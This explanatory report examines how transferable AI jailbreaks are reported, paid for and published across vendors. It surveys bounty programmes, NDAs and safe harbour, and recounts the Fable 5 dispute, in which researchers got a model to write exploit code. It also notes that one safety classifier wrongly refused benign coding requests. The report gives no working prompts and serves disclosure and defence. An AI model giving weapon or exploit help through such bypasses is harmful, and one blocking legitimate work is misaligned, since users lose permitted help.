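# Reporting, paying for and publishing AI safeguard bypasses that work across vendors

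## What a transferable bypass is, and how software flaws are normally disclosed

A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting past an AI model's protections against giving harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon. The companies that make or serve AI models, here called vendors, find many bypasses themselves. Outsiders find others, some of which are transferable, meaning that they work with little or no change on models from more than one vendor. Whoever discovers a transferable bypass has to decide whom to tell, how long to keep quiet, what to publish and whether to expect payment. Security researchers and software companies have argued over the same decisions for decades, and the practices they settled on are the obvious place to start, though it is unsettled how well they fit AI. In September 2025 two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre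 (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, named the handling of attacks that transfer across models as a question for further research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### The protections on a deployed model

Several layers of protection stand between a harmful request and a harmful answer. The innermost is the model's own training. Vendors use human feedback to train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they also train it on examples of attacks that have worked, which is called adversarial training.

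Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the user's request or the model's answer and block whatever looks dangerous, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's description of the safeguards on one of its Claude models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that with classifiers in place, a harmful request must get past several machine-learning systems instead of one.

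The outermost layer works at the account level, where vendors limit who may use their most capable models, review usage for signs of misuse, often afterwards, and ban offenders. These controls matter for disclosure because a person testing safeguards in good faith looks much like a person attacking them, and enforcement can inadvertently hinder useful safety research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

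A bypass is a technique that defeats these layers through ordinary use of the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a system's own user writes prompts to get around the restrictions on a model's output. Altering a model's parameters to remove its refusals is a different category, and so is a gap in coverage, where the vendor has left something unguarded. The AI Security Institute has seen models answer some malicious requests directly, with no bypass. A bypass report, by contrast, shows the vendor that an existing safeguard can be defeated.

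### Universal and transferable bypasses

People often confuse universal bypasses with transferable ones. A universal bypass works for many different harmful requests on one model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines universal attacks as those that work across a range of malicious requests "for a given model". A transferable bypass works on models from more than one vendor, however many requests it unlocks. NIST also distinguishes the two, writing that attacks may be universal, transferable or both. Its definition of "transferable" is slightly wider, because it includes attacks that work on any model beyond the one where they first succeeded. A bypass that works on one OpenAI model and then on another would meet that definition, but vendors wouldn't need to coordinate, because OpenAI could deal with both.

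The difference determines who needs to hear about a finding. A bypass that opens every forbidden subject on one company's model but fails everywhere else may be very dangerous, but that company can handle it alone. If a bypass extracts only one kind of prohibited answer but works on eight companies' models, each company has a smaller problem, yet someone has to reach all eight. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, missed this distinction when it covered a universal bypass that the AI Security Institute had found in one model. It classed such findings as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A particular universal bypass may be a coordination problem, but only testing it on a second vendor's model can show that.

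The Institute's testers have found universal bypasses in every system they examined, but this does not mean that one bypass worked on all of them. In two tests on models released six months apart, a publicly known technique got past the older model's safeguards after ten minutes of expert work, while the newer model took more than seven hours and a newly developed attack.

It is well documented that some bypasses transfer between models. NIST writes that techniques for getting round defences are "often common between different kinds of models and different kinds of misuse". In *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that handles reports of software flaws, named services from eight vendors as vulnerable to one bypass in nearly the same wording. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and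 Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a bypass is more likely to transfer the stronger it is on the first model and the more similarly the two models represent text internally, though transfer remains inconsistent.

Because transfer is inconsistent, a finder (the person or team that discovers the flaw) cannot infer from one success which other vendors have the same problem, and a vendor cannot infer from a flaw in a rival's model that its own is safe. Deciding whether a bypass transfers also requires a criterion for success. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transfer using a criterion fixed in advance, such as the verdict of a safety classifier or a human rater. A finder and a vendor who apply different criteria can disagree about whether the bypass worked, even when they look at the same output.

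### How software flaws are normally disclosed

The simplest software disclosure involves two parties: the finder of a flaw and the vendor whose product contains it. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, who confirms it, then writes and releases a patch. One or both of them then publish an advisory, which is a public notice of the flaw, whom it affects and what has been done about it.

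When a flaw affects several vendors, a third-party coordinator can pass the report to all of them and arrange the timing of publication. CERT/CC is the best-known coordinator. Since 1988 it has accepted reports, brokered fixes across vendors and arranged embargoes (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). An embargo is an agreed period during which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret, typically limited to a few months in software.

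This arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, came out of a long dispute between two simpler policies. Under full publication, the finder tells everyone at once. Users learn that they are exposed, and the vendor can no longer ignore the problem, but attackers get the details before a patch exists. Under purely private reporting, the finder tells only the vendor. Attackers learn nothing from the finder, but neither do users, and the vendor alone decides when or whether to fix the flaw. Coordinated disclosure combines a private report with later publication, and its deadline gives the vendor a reason to act and the finder a reason to wait.

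Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work at AI safety non-profits and have found bypasses themselves, call the result a "hard-won compromise" under which no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. It depends on good behaviour by both researchers and vendors. They cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft products as an example of what happens when vendors make legal threats or break their commitments.

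Even after a flaw is fixed, attackers can sometimes build a working exploit from the public report or the patch, as Anthropic acknowledged in a July 2026 account of its safeguards. The company still endorsed the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure does more good than harm, because a published report helps the people repairing systems more than it helps attackers.

Secrecy also carries a risk that grows with time, because someone else may find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, and use it. An embargo can't prevent this, since it only keeps honest people quiet.

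Payment is separate from disclosure. The NCSC invites reports of flaws in its own websites but says it offers no money for them. Some vendors run bug bounties, programmes that pay outside finders for valid reports. In a pooled bounty, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for AI, several vendors contribute to one fund that pays finders. A finder can instead sell to a broker, a firm that buys flaws and resells them, often to governments. A broker's customer usually wants to use the flaw, so the sale gives nobody a reason to tell the vendor.

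Two legal instruments affect what a finder can safely do. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the finder from revealing what they found. Unlike an embargo, it may never expire. Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith research. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that AI vendors commit to taking no legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the rules of engagement. Without safe harbour, the account layer described above also applies to good-faith finders.

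### How a bypass differs from a software bug

Programmers can usually trace a software bug to an error in a particular part of the code and correct it, but a bypass has no such location. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that data shapes a machine-learning model where a programmer's logic would shape ordinary software, so the model's weaknesses are often harder to pin down, though they can be easy to exploit. According to CNAS, training gives a model an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Better data can sharpen that boundary, but no model draws it perfectly, and in principle every model stays vulnerable.

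Vendors therefore collect examples of the attack and train the model or a classifier to recognise them. This stops the reported wording and some similar ones, but it is hard to know beforehand how far the protection extends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a "cat and mouse" game in which developers keep updating models against known attacks while adversaries look for new ones.

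People disagree about how hard these bypasses are to fix. Google has argued that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject that, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of bypasses from a few examples. The two sides may be describing different bypasses. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for both by letting graders raise the rating of a bypass that exploits a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch.

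Deciding when to disclose a bypass is difficult because a fix may be incomplete. A coordinator of software flaws can wait for the patches and then publish. A vendor's fix for a bypass may cover the reported version but leave a variant that a careful reader of the advisory could work out. Fixes are also a matter of degree, because a bypass may work on some attempts and fail on others. In the AI Security Institute's two tests, the successful attacks worked 98% and 89% of the time. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about harmful outputs to state how often those outputs appear. When Anthropic responded to a reported bypass of its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said that a new classifier blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases, which is a strong result but does not mean the flaw is gone.

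The same classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This is the clearest difference from software, where a security patch does not normally make a product refuse legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin, to be more certain of catching the dangerous ones. Its biology safeguards for Fable 5 started with a very broad classifier, and Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to let benign uses through.

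How much a fix hurts legitimate users depends on the subject. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a category of misuse with few innocent applications may be easier to defend against without hurting them. Cybersecurity is a hard case, because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. Two vendors with different customers could therefore reasonably respond to the same report in different ways, one by refusing more requests and the other by accepting some of the risk. A coordinator who waits for every vendor to reach the same standard of repair might wait a long time.

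Most software flaws stay open until users install the patch, and telling them to do so is a large part of an advisory's purpose. An AI vendor that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user of that service at once. An advisory about a hosted model is therefore less useful for getting the public to act and more useful for informing governments, other vendors and the businesses that build on the model. Longpre and Appel point out that companies integrate AI models into prominent products, often without the public knowing, so nobody has a full list of who would benefit from a report.

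Open-weight models lack this advantage. Anyone can download the parameters and run a copy, which the vendor can't recall or force to update. The vendor can release a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. The AI Security Institute notes that users can also cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. A bypass therefore adds little to what a determined misuser of an open-weight model can already do.

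The greater danger is to the hosted models. Malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to identify flaws in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they can do it outside the closed vendor's monitoring. This makes rediscovery harder to estimate, since the search leaves no trace in any vendor's records. If an embargo lasts until every affected model is safe, and one of those models is open-weight, the embargo will never end. It must therefore end once the hosted models are safe or on a fixed date.

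### One report, many vendors

A finder who reports a transferable bypass to one vendor protects only that vendor's users. According to Longpre and Appel, this is common, and many researchers do not report flaws at all. Passing the report to the other affected vendors lets them protect their users too, and takes almost no further research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* gives some evidence that vendors can use each other's findings. Six members of this industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have shared information about bypasses and other risks under an agreement signed in March 2025. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms, though it gives no figures.

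Telling more vendors about a bypass also raises the chance that it leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor independently has a 2% chance of leaking a report before all the others have responded. The chance of at least one leak is then 2% with one vendor and about 15% (1 − 0.98⁸) with eight. Leaving some vendors out lowers the risk, but their staff will not know what to look for, and their models will remain open to anyone who rediscovers the bypass.

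The damage from a leak also falls unevenly. When a flaw affects only one vendor, that vendor suffers if it leaks the details, so it has good reason to be careful. With a transferable bypass, a vendor that has already fixed its own model loses little if the details get out. The harm falls on vendors still working on a fix, and on anyone harmed through their models in the meantime.

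## What AI vendors accept, what they pay and what they forbid

Someone who finds a transferable bypass will usually start with the affected vendors' own reporting programmes. These differ in which bypasses they accept, who may take part, what they pay and what the finder must promise in return. The differences are mostly an inconvenience when reporting to one company, but they matter more to someone who wants to warn several, because one programme's terms may forbid telling the next vendor.

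### How many vendors take bypass reports

Most AI vendors do not invite reports of bypasses. The broadest evidence comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. The researchers took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm, and searched bounty platforms, the web and each company's site for a way to report flaws. They coded the passages about AI by hand. Two of the researchers separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement). They used archived web pages to track policy changes up to August 2025.

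Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that provide their own models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no such channel.

Bypasses were among the least accepted findings. Only three of the eleven policies that mentioned them accepted reports of them. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, accepted reports of it, and all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of that. Vendors were more willing to accept reports of flaws that threatened their property or their customers' data than of flaws that let a user obtain harmful help.

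The acceptance rate is based on only eleven companies, so a policy change at one would move it by nine percentage points. The survey also could not cover the contents of private programmes, which include the main bounties for bypasses. Policies were changing quickly. Piao and colleagues found seven companies revising their AI terms in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the part of 2025 that they covered.

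Many AI products run on another company's model. A finder who gets past the safeguards in such a product may not know whose model it uses or whether the product's maker could fix the problem. Piao and colleagues recommend that makers of AI applications either forward relevant reports to the model's vendor or disclose which AI services they depend on.

### One bypass, seven vendors

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave published an audit of the reporting channels at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting a bypass. They read the vendors' terms and drew on their own attempts to report bypasses, and both are campaigning for a different system. The audit did not cover Microsoft or DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

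OpenAI pays for universal bypasses only in biology. It sets a fixed list of biological safety questions, and a bypass succeeds if it gets the model to answer all of them. Until this year the bounty opened for limited periods, but in July OpenAI (2026) made it a permanent private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. A bypass that unlocks help with hacking, or gets the model to answer only one of the biology questions, cannot win the main prize.

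OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty is a poor alternative. When it launched the programme in March, OpenAI (2026) put jailbreaks out of scope and pointed finders to its private campaigns. It may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A bypass could meet the harm condition, but the usual fix is to retrain a model or a classifier on examples, which is hardly a discrete step.

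Anthropic has different terms for biology and cybersecurity bypasses. Its biology bounty, much like OpenAI's, requires an application or invitation and an NDA. For cybersecurity, it opened a programme for bypasses of its Fable 5 model on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that this programme pays nothing, but that anyone may submit without an NDA and may publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The terms also explicitly allow finders to report the same bypass to other affected vendors.

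Anthropic accepts reports of other bypasses by email. Its security bounty policy, published in May 2026, excludes jailbreaks but asks people who find them to send enough detail for the company to replicate the problem. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* also describes a public form, opened in 2025, for universal bypasses that produce information about biological threats. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that on this form Anthropic promised to reply to successful submissions within seven days but did not mention a reward.

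Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a finder who isn't in a bounty program has nowhere to safely disclose a bypass to developers if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That somewhat overstates the problem at Anthropic, which does give such finders an address. But with only an address, a finder still doesn't know when they may publish or whether the company will treat the testing as a violation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that they have needed personal contacts at vendors to get findings to the right team, and most finders don't have any.

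Google's bounty for AI flaws covers problems such as model theft and leaks of users' data, but excludes safeguard bypasses. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products for those, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but receives no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. Google also has a separate form for legal complaints, where it warns that submitting one does not guarantee any action. Both tools deal with individual answers, so the finder cannot describe the method that produced them.

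Google has said it leaves bypasses out because repairs take long-term work across disciplines, a bypass only "impacts a user's own session", and fully mitigating the problem may be "completely infeasible", according to Piao and colleagues. The point about sessions makes sense in ordinary security, where the victim of a flaw is usually another user or the company. Piao and colleagues' comparison with a spell-checker supports it, since nobody expects the maker to stop the tool from correcting abusive text. The comparison works less well when a model's answer could help someone build a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

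Complete protection may be infeasible, as Google says, even if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that repairs need not take so long. But a report can be useful even when the fix is only partial, and OpenAI's history suggests that vendors can come to accept this. In 2023 OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bounty because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, but it now pays for a narrow set of them. The fixed list of questions gives it something definite to pay for, although the underlying weakness is as hard to remove as before.

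Meta limits its bounty to privacy and security flaws. It has justified excluding some AI flaws by saying they "cannot consistently be reproduced", which would count against any bypass that works only on some attempts. SpaceXAI also excludes model issues from its bounty, but provides an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal bypass, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This was a single report, but it was serious enough to deserve an answer.

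It is less clear whether Microsoft accepts bypasses. It pays for reports of AI flaws and publishes a table of how it rates their severity. Piao and colleagues place it among nine "active supporters", the most welcoming group in their survey. That group also includes Google and Meta, which both exclude bypasses, so being in it does not show that Microsoft would accept them.

The evidence for the Chinese vendors is older. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, listed no bounty for universal bypasses at DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Either company may have started one since, and a company without a bounty may still read reports sent by email.

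| Vendor and channel | Does it take bypasses? | Who may enter | Top reward for a bypass | NDA | May the finder tell other vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal bypasses in biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Yes | Unclear; the NDA covers all findings |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | No, with possible case-by-case exceptions | Open to the public | None listed | None stated | Not stated |
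| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal bypasses in biology | Accepted applicants and invitees | $25,000 or $35,000; accounts differ | Yes | Unclear; needs Anthropic's consent to disclose |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, email address | Other bypasses | Anyone | None stated | None stated | Unclear |
| Google, in-product tools | Individual harmful answers | Any user | None | None stated | Not stated |
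| Meta, security bounty | No | Does not apply | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| SpaceXAI, email address | Model issues | Anyone | None stated | None stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, AI bounty | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek and Zhipu AI | No bounty as of July 2025 | Does not apply | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### What a bypass earns

OpenAI offers the highest reward in the table, which it doubled from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026. Anthropic's current maximum is less certain. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal bypass in August 2024 and raised the limit to $25,000 in May 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The Effective Altruism Forum post gives a more recent but second-hand figure of $35,000.

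These amounts are maximums, and the rules for earning them are strict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered the full $25,000 for the first universal bypass to clear all five questions. Whoever came second could get a smaller award at most, even with an entirely different technique. Security bounties are usually more generous. Anthropic's, for example, pays only the first person to report a particular flaw, but a different flaw can still earn a reward. In July OpenAI offered its $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and did not say whether more than one finder could win it.

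Paying only the first finder encourages people to report quickly and limits the vendor's costs, but it also makes finders' pay uncertain. If a finder has, say, a one-in-five chance of being the first to succeed, a $25,000 prize is worth $5,000 on average, possibly for weeks of skilled work. Once someone has won, other people have no assured payment to work for, although the vendor would still benefit from hearing about bypasses that the winner did not find. The rule also puts finders of transferable bypasses at a disadvantage if they take time to warn other vendors, because a competitor might claim the prize in the meantime.

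OpenAI says it may also grant smaller awards for "partial wins" at its discretion, which might cover a bypass that works on three questions out of five. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a fixed $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions using several prompts, but the April 2026 rules contain no such prize. Discretion lets a vendor reward useful work that its rules don't cover, but a finder cannot know beforehand what partial success is worth. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report complaints on Hacker News, a technology forum, that participants who sign the NDA have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submission.

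A finder who doesn't qualify for either biology bounty can try a third party. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN that covers models from 14 named vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The prices in 0DIN's *Program Scope* depend on the type of flaw:

- $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails
- $2,500 for escaping the restricted environment in which a model runs code
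- $5,000 for injecting harmful or misleading material into what a model reads or writes
- $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters

0DIN pays at most $1,000 for a bypass, compared with OpenAI's prize of $50,000, but it does not require the bypass to be universal. For several vendors' models, it does not accept bypasses that concern illicit drugs.

OpenAI pays more for conventional security flaws than for bypasses, at least at the top of the scale. In November 2026 it raised its rewards for exceptional critical flaws to as much as $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Up to $100,000 of that is the base reward, and the rest comes from bonuses, including one for high-quality reports and one for loyal participants. Very few findings will qualify. Other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT earn a base reward of up to $30,000,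 which is less than the biology prize. OpenAI makes no comparable offer for bypasses outside biology.

Typical rewards can also be far below the maximum. OpenAI's public safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. When the Effective Altruism Forum post appeared, the programme had rewarded six findings, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Other possibilities it raised were that too few people knew of the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly.

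None of these price lists includes extra payment for a bypass that also works on other companies' models. OpenAI would pay the same $50,000 for a universal bypass that worked only on GPT-5.6 as for one that worked on every major model. A finder therefore has no financial reason to test a bypass on other companies' models, unless they plan to submit it to another vendor's bounty program.

### What the non-disclosure agreements forbid

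NDAs may prevent a finder from entering one bypass in both biology bounties, which could together pay up to $85,000. OpenAI's terms for the April bounty state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic bars participants from revealing bypasses outside its programme without express consent, even after it has fixed them. A finder who reports a bypass to one company and then to the other might therefore break the agreement with the first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous, because neither agreement clearly permits disclosure beyond the first vendor.

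The order in which a finder approaches vendors therefore matters. A cautious finder would first write to the companies that require no NDA, then apply to a bounty. That protects more users, but it takes time and puts the prize at risk. It also doesn't resolve the conflict between OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes, which both require an NDA.

Vendors have good reasons to want confidentiality. The main one, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, is that publishing a bypass before the vendor has fixed it could enable serious harm. An embargo serves the same purpose but often depends on goodwill. A vendor can enforce a contract in court, which may reassure it when participants have applied over the internet.

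Some of the material also stays dangerous after a fix. A successful entry in a biology bounty contains detailed answers to questions the vendor considers hazardous, and those answers are just as useful to an attacker after the model stops giving them. The method may remain useful too if the fix missed a variant. Some programmes also show participants unreleased work. Anthropic's 2025 bounty gave them early access to a new version of its classifiers, and few companies would do that without an NDA.

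These arguments support keeping prompts and dangerous answers secret, perhaps for a long time, but they are less persuasive for the rest of what the agreements cover. OpenAI's agreement covers communications, so a participant could not reveal how long the company took to respond or whether it disputed the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that contain no exception for telling a government, and they conclude that the NDAs protect vendors' reputations more than they protect the public, since neither policymakers nor users can find out how common bypasses are or how quickly vendors deal with them.

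An NDA may also deter people from reporting at all. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A Hacker News user interested in OpenAI's biology bounty wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many finders choose to publish on X rather than sign. If that is common, NDAs are causing some of the early publication they are supposed to prevent. But the evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has counted the people who decline to take part.

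Software bounties have the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have documented a recent spread of NDAs in these bounties and argue that it is eroding coordinated disclosure. Under that older practice, a finder could still tell other affected parties privately during the embargo.

The two authors propose a narrower NDA as a compromise. It would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. It would also make exceptions for governments and for other vendors whose models are affected. This would preserve most of the protection that vendors can reasonably ask for. But a general description can still help a skilled attacker, so somebody would have to decide how much detail it may include.

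Anthropic's cyber programme accepts bypass reports without an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber than about biology because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. They may be right, but concern about harm alone could have led to the same two policies. Defenders can often patch software against an attack that a model helped to design, but there is no equivalent patch for a biological weapon.

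### Legal exposure and safe harbour

The NDA-bound bounties authorise the testing they cover. Someone who works outside them usually breaks the vendor's rules just by looking for a bypass, because usage policies prohibit attempts to obtain harmful output. The vendor could close the person's account or sue for breach of contract. In the United States, a finder might also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts getting round technical protections on copyrighted works. It is uncertain how far either law applies to someone who only types prompts. Vendors' policies seldom clarify this. Piao and colleagues found that, among policies that didn't mention AI, three quarters of those with a clause on legal compliance named no specific law.

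Safe harbour clauses are meant to reduce this risk. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not. The 67% figure probably overstates the protection for bypass research, because a safe harbour normally covers only research that follows the policy, and most policies that mention bypasses exclude them.

In its security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that complies with the policy. Finders must not exploit a flaw further than needed to prove it exists, or demand payment as a condition of disclosing it. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith. The policy puts bypasses out of scope but invites people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise covers someone who does so. The promise is also limited to legal action and does not guarantee that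 the finder's account will stay open.

Two other parts of Anthropic's policy are hard to reconcile when a bypass works across vendors. Anthropic tells finders they are free to report similar flaws to other organisations and that it will never try to stop them. It also asks them not to reveal a flaw's existence to any third party until they have its written confirmation. A finder could presumably tell Google that a bypass works on Google's model. Adding that it also works on Claude might break the second rule, though Google would need to know this to coordinate a response. Anthropic itself can share the details with third parties as needed to fix the flaw, because anyone who submits a report gives it that right.

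A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. To confirm that a bypass works on seven vendors' models, a finder has to test all seven and take a separate legal risk with each. The safest course is to test one model, report to its vendor and not check whether the bypass works on the others. If finders do this, each report will look like an isolated problem, and nobody will know to warn the other six vendors.

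### Fear of liability among vendors

Vendors face their own legal risks, which may discourage them from collecting reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." If someone used a bypass to cause serious harm, victims who sued would try to show that the vendor knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable care. A dated report in the vendor's files would help them considerably. A vendor that expected such a lawsuit might prefer to have no reporting channel, or to leave reports unanswered.

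This worry is greater for bypasses than for ordinary bugs because fixes for bypasses are often partial. An AI vendor could accumulate records of dangers that it knew about and did not fully remove.

There is some evidence that vendors care about this kind of liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI retreated from its support after public criticism. But wanting less liability doesn't mean a vendor would ignore reports to avoid it. OpenAI is one of the two companies that pay people to find bypasses, and every successful entry adds to its records. Its NDA keeps those records from the public, but would not normally stop a court from ordering OpenAI to produce them.

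Refusing to accept reports also carries legal risks. A plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have provided a way to report dangerous flaws, particularly when its competitors did. A vendor that can show it assessed a report and acted promptly may be better placed in court than one that ignored it. How a company weighs these risks probably depends on how confident it is that it can act on the reports it receives. SpaceXAI's silence in 2025 could mean that it wanted to avoid a paper trail or that its safety team was understaffed.

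## Grading how serious a bypass is

Once a vendor has accepted a report, someone must decide how serious the bypass is. A bounty that pays more for worse flaws depends on this grade, and so does the choice between an emergency fix that may block legitimate users and a slower, more careful one. The grade also affects how long to keep the details secret, because a long embargo makes little sense for a bypass that reveals only what a search engine would. When a bypass works across vendors, several of them make these decisions about the same technique. They will struggle to agree on a publication date if one vendor considers it an emergency and another considers it minor.

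Software companies can rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI vendors had no equivalent in June 2026, when a dispute over one bypass took a leading model offline for nearly three weeks.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic says the model underlying both finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations doing defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

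On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. on 12 June giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

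That evening the government issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws, and every model tested reproduced the exploit code. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, released on the day of the directive, that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass.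 It was therefore arguing that Fable 5 had provided nothing that other models could not, and not that one bypass had defeated every vendor's safeguards.

Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, read the report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

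Officials disagreed, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump adviser David Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted model, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Another official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

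Anthropic seems to have judged the bypass by what Amazon's researchers had obtained with it, while officials seem to have worried about what else it might let through, given how capable the underlying model was. Anthropic's tests only partly address that worry, since matching a handful of outputs does not prove that the technique couldn't produce something worse. But Anthropic says the directive contained no specifics, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had evidence of anything worse.

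The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for the controls. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributes them to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If that was a reason, even agreeing on a grade for the bypass might not have prevented the shutdown.

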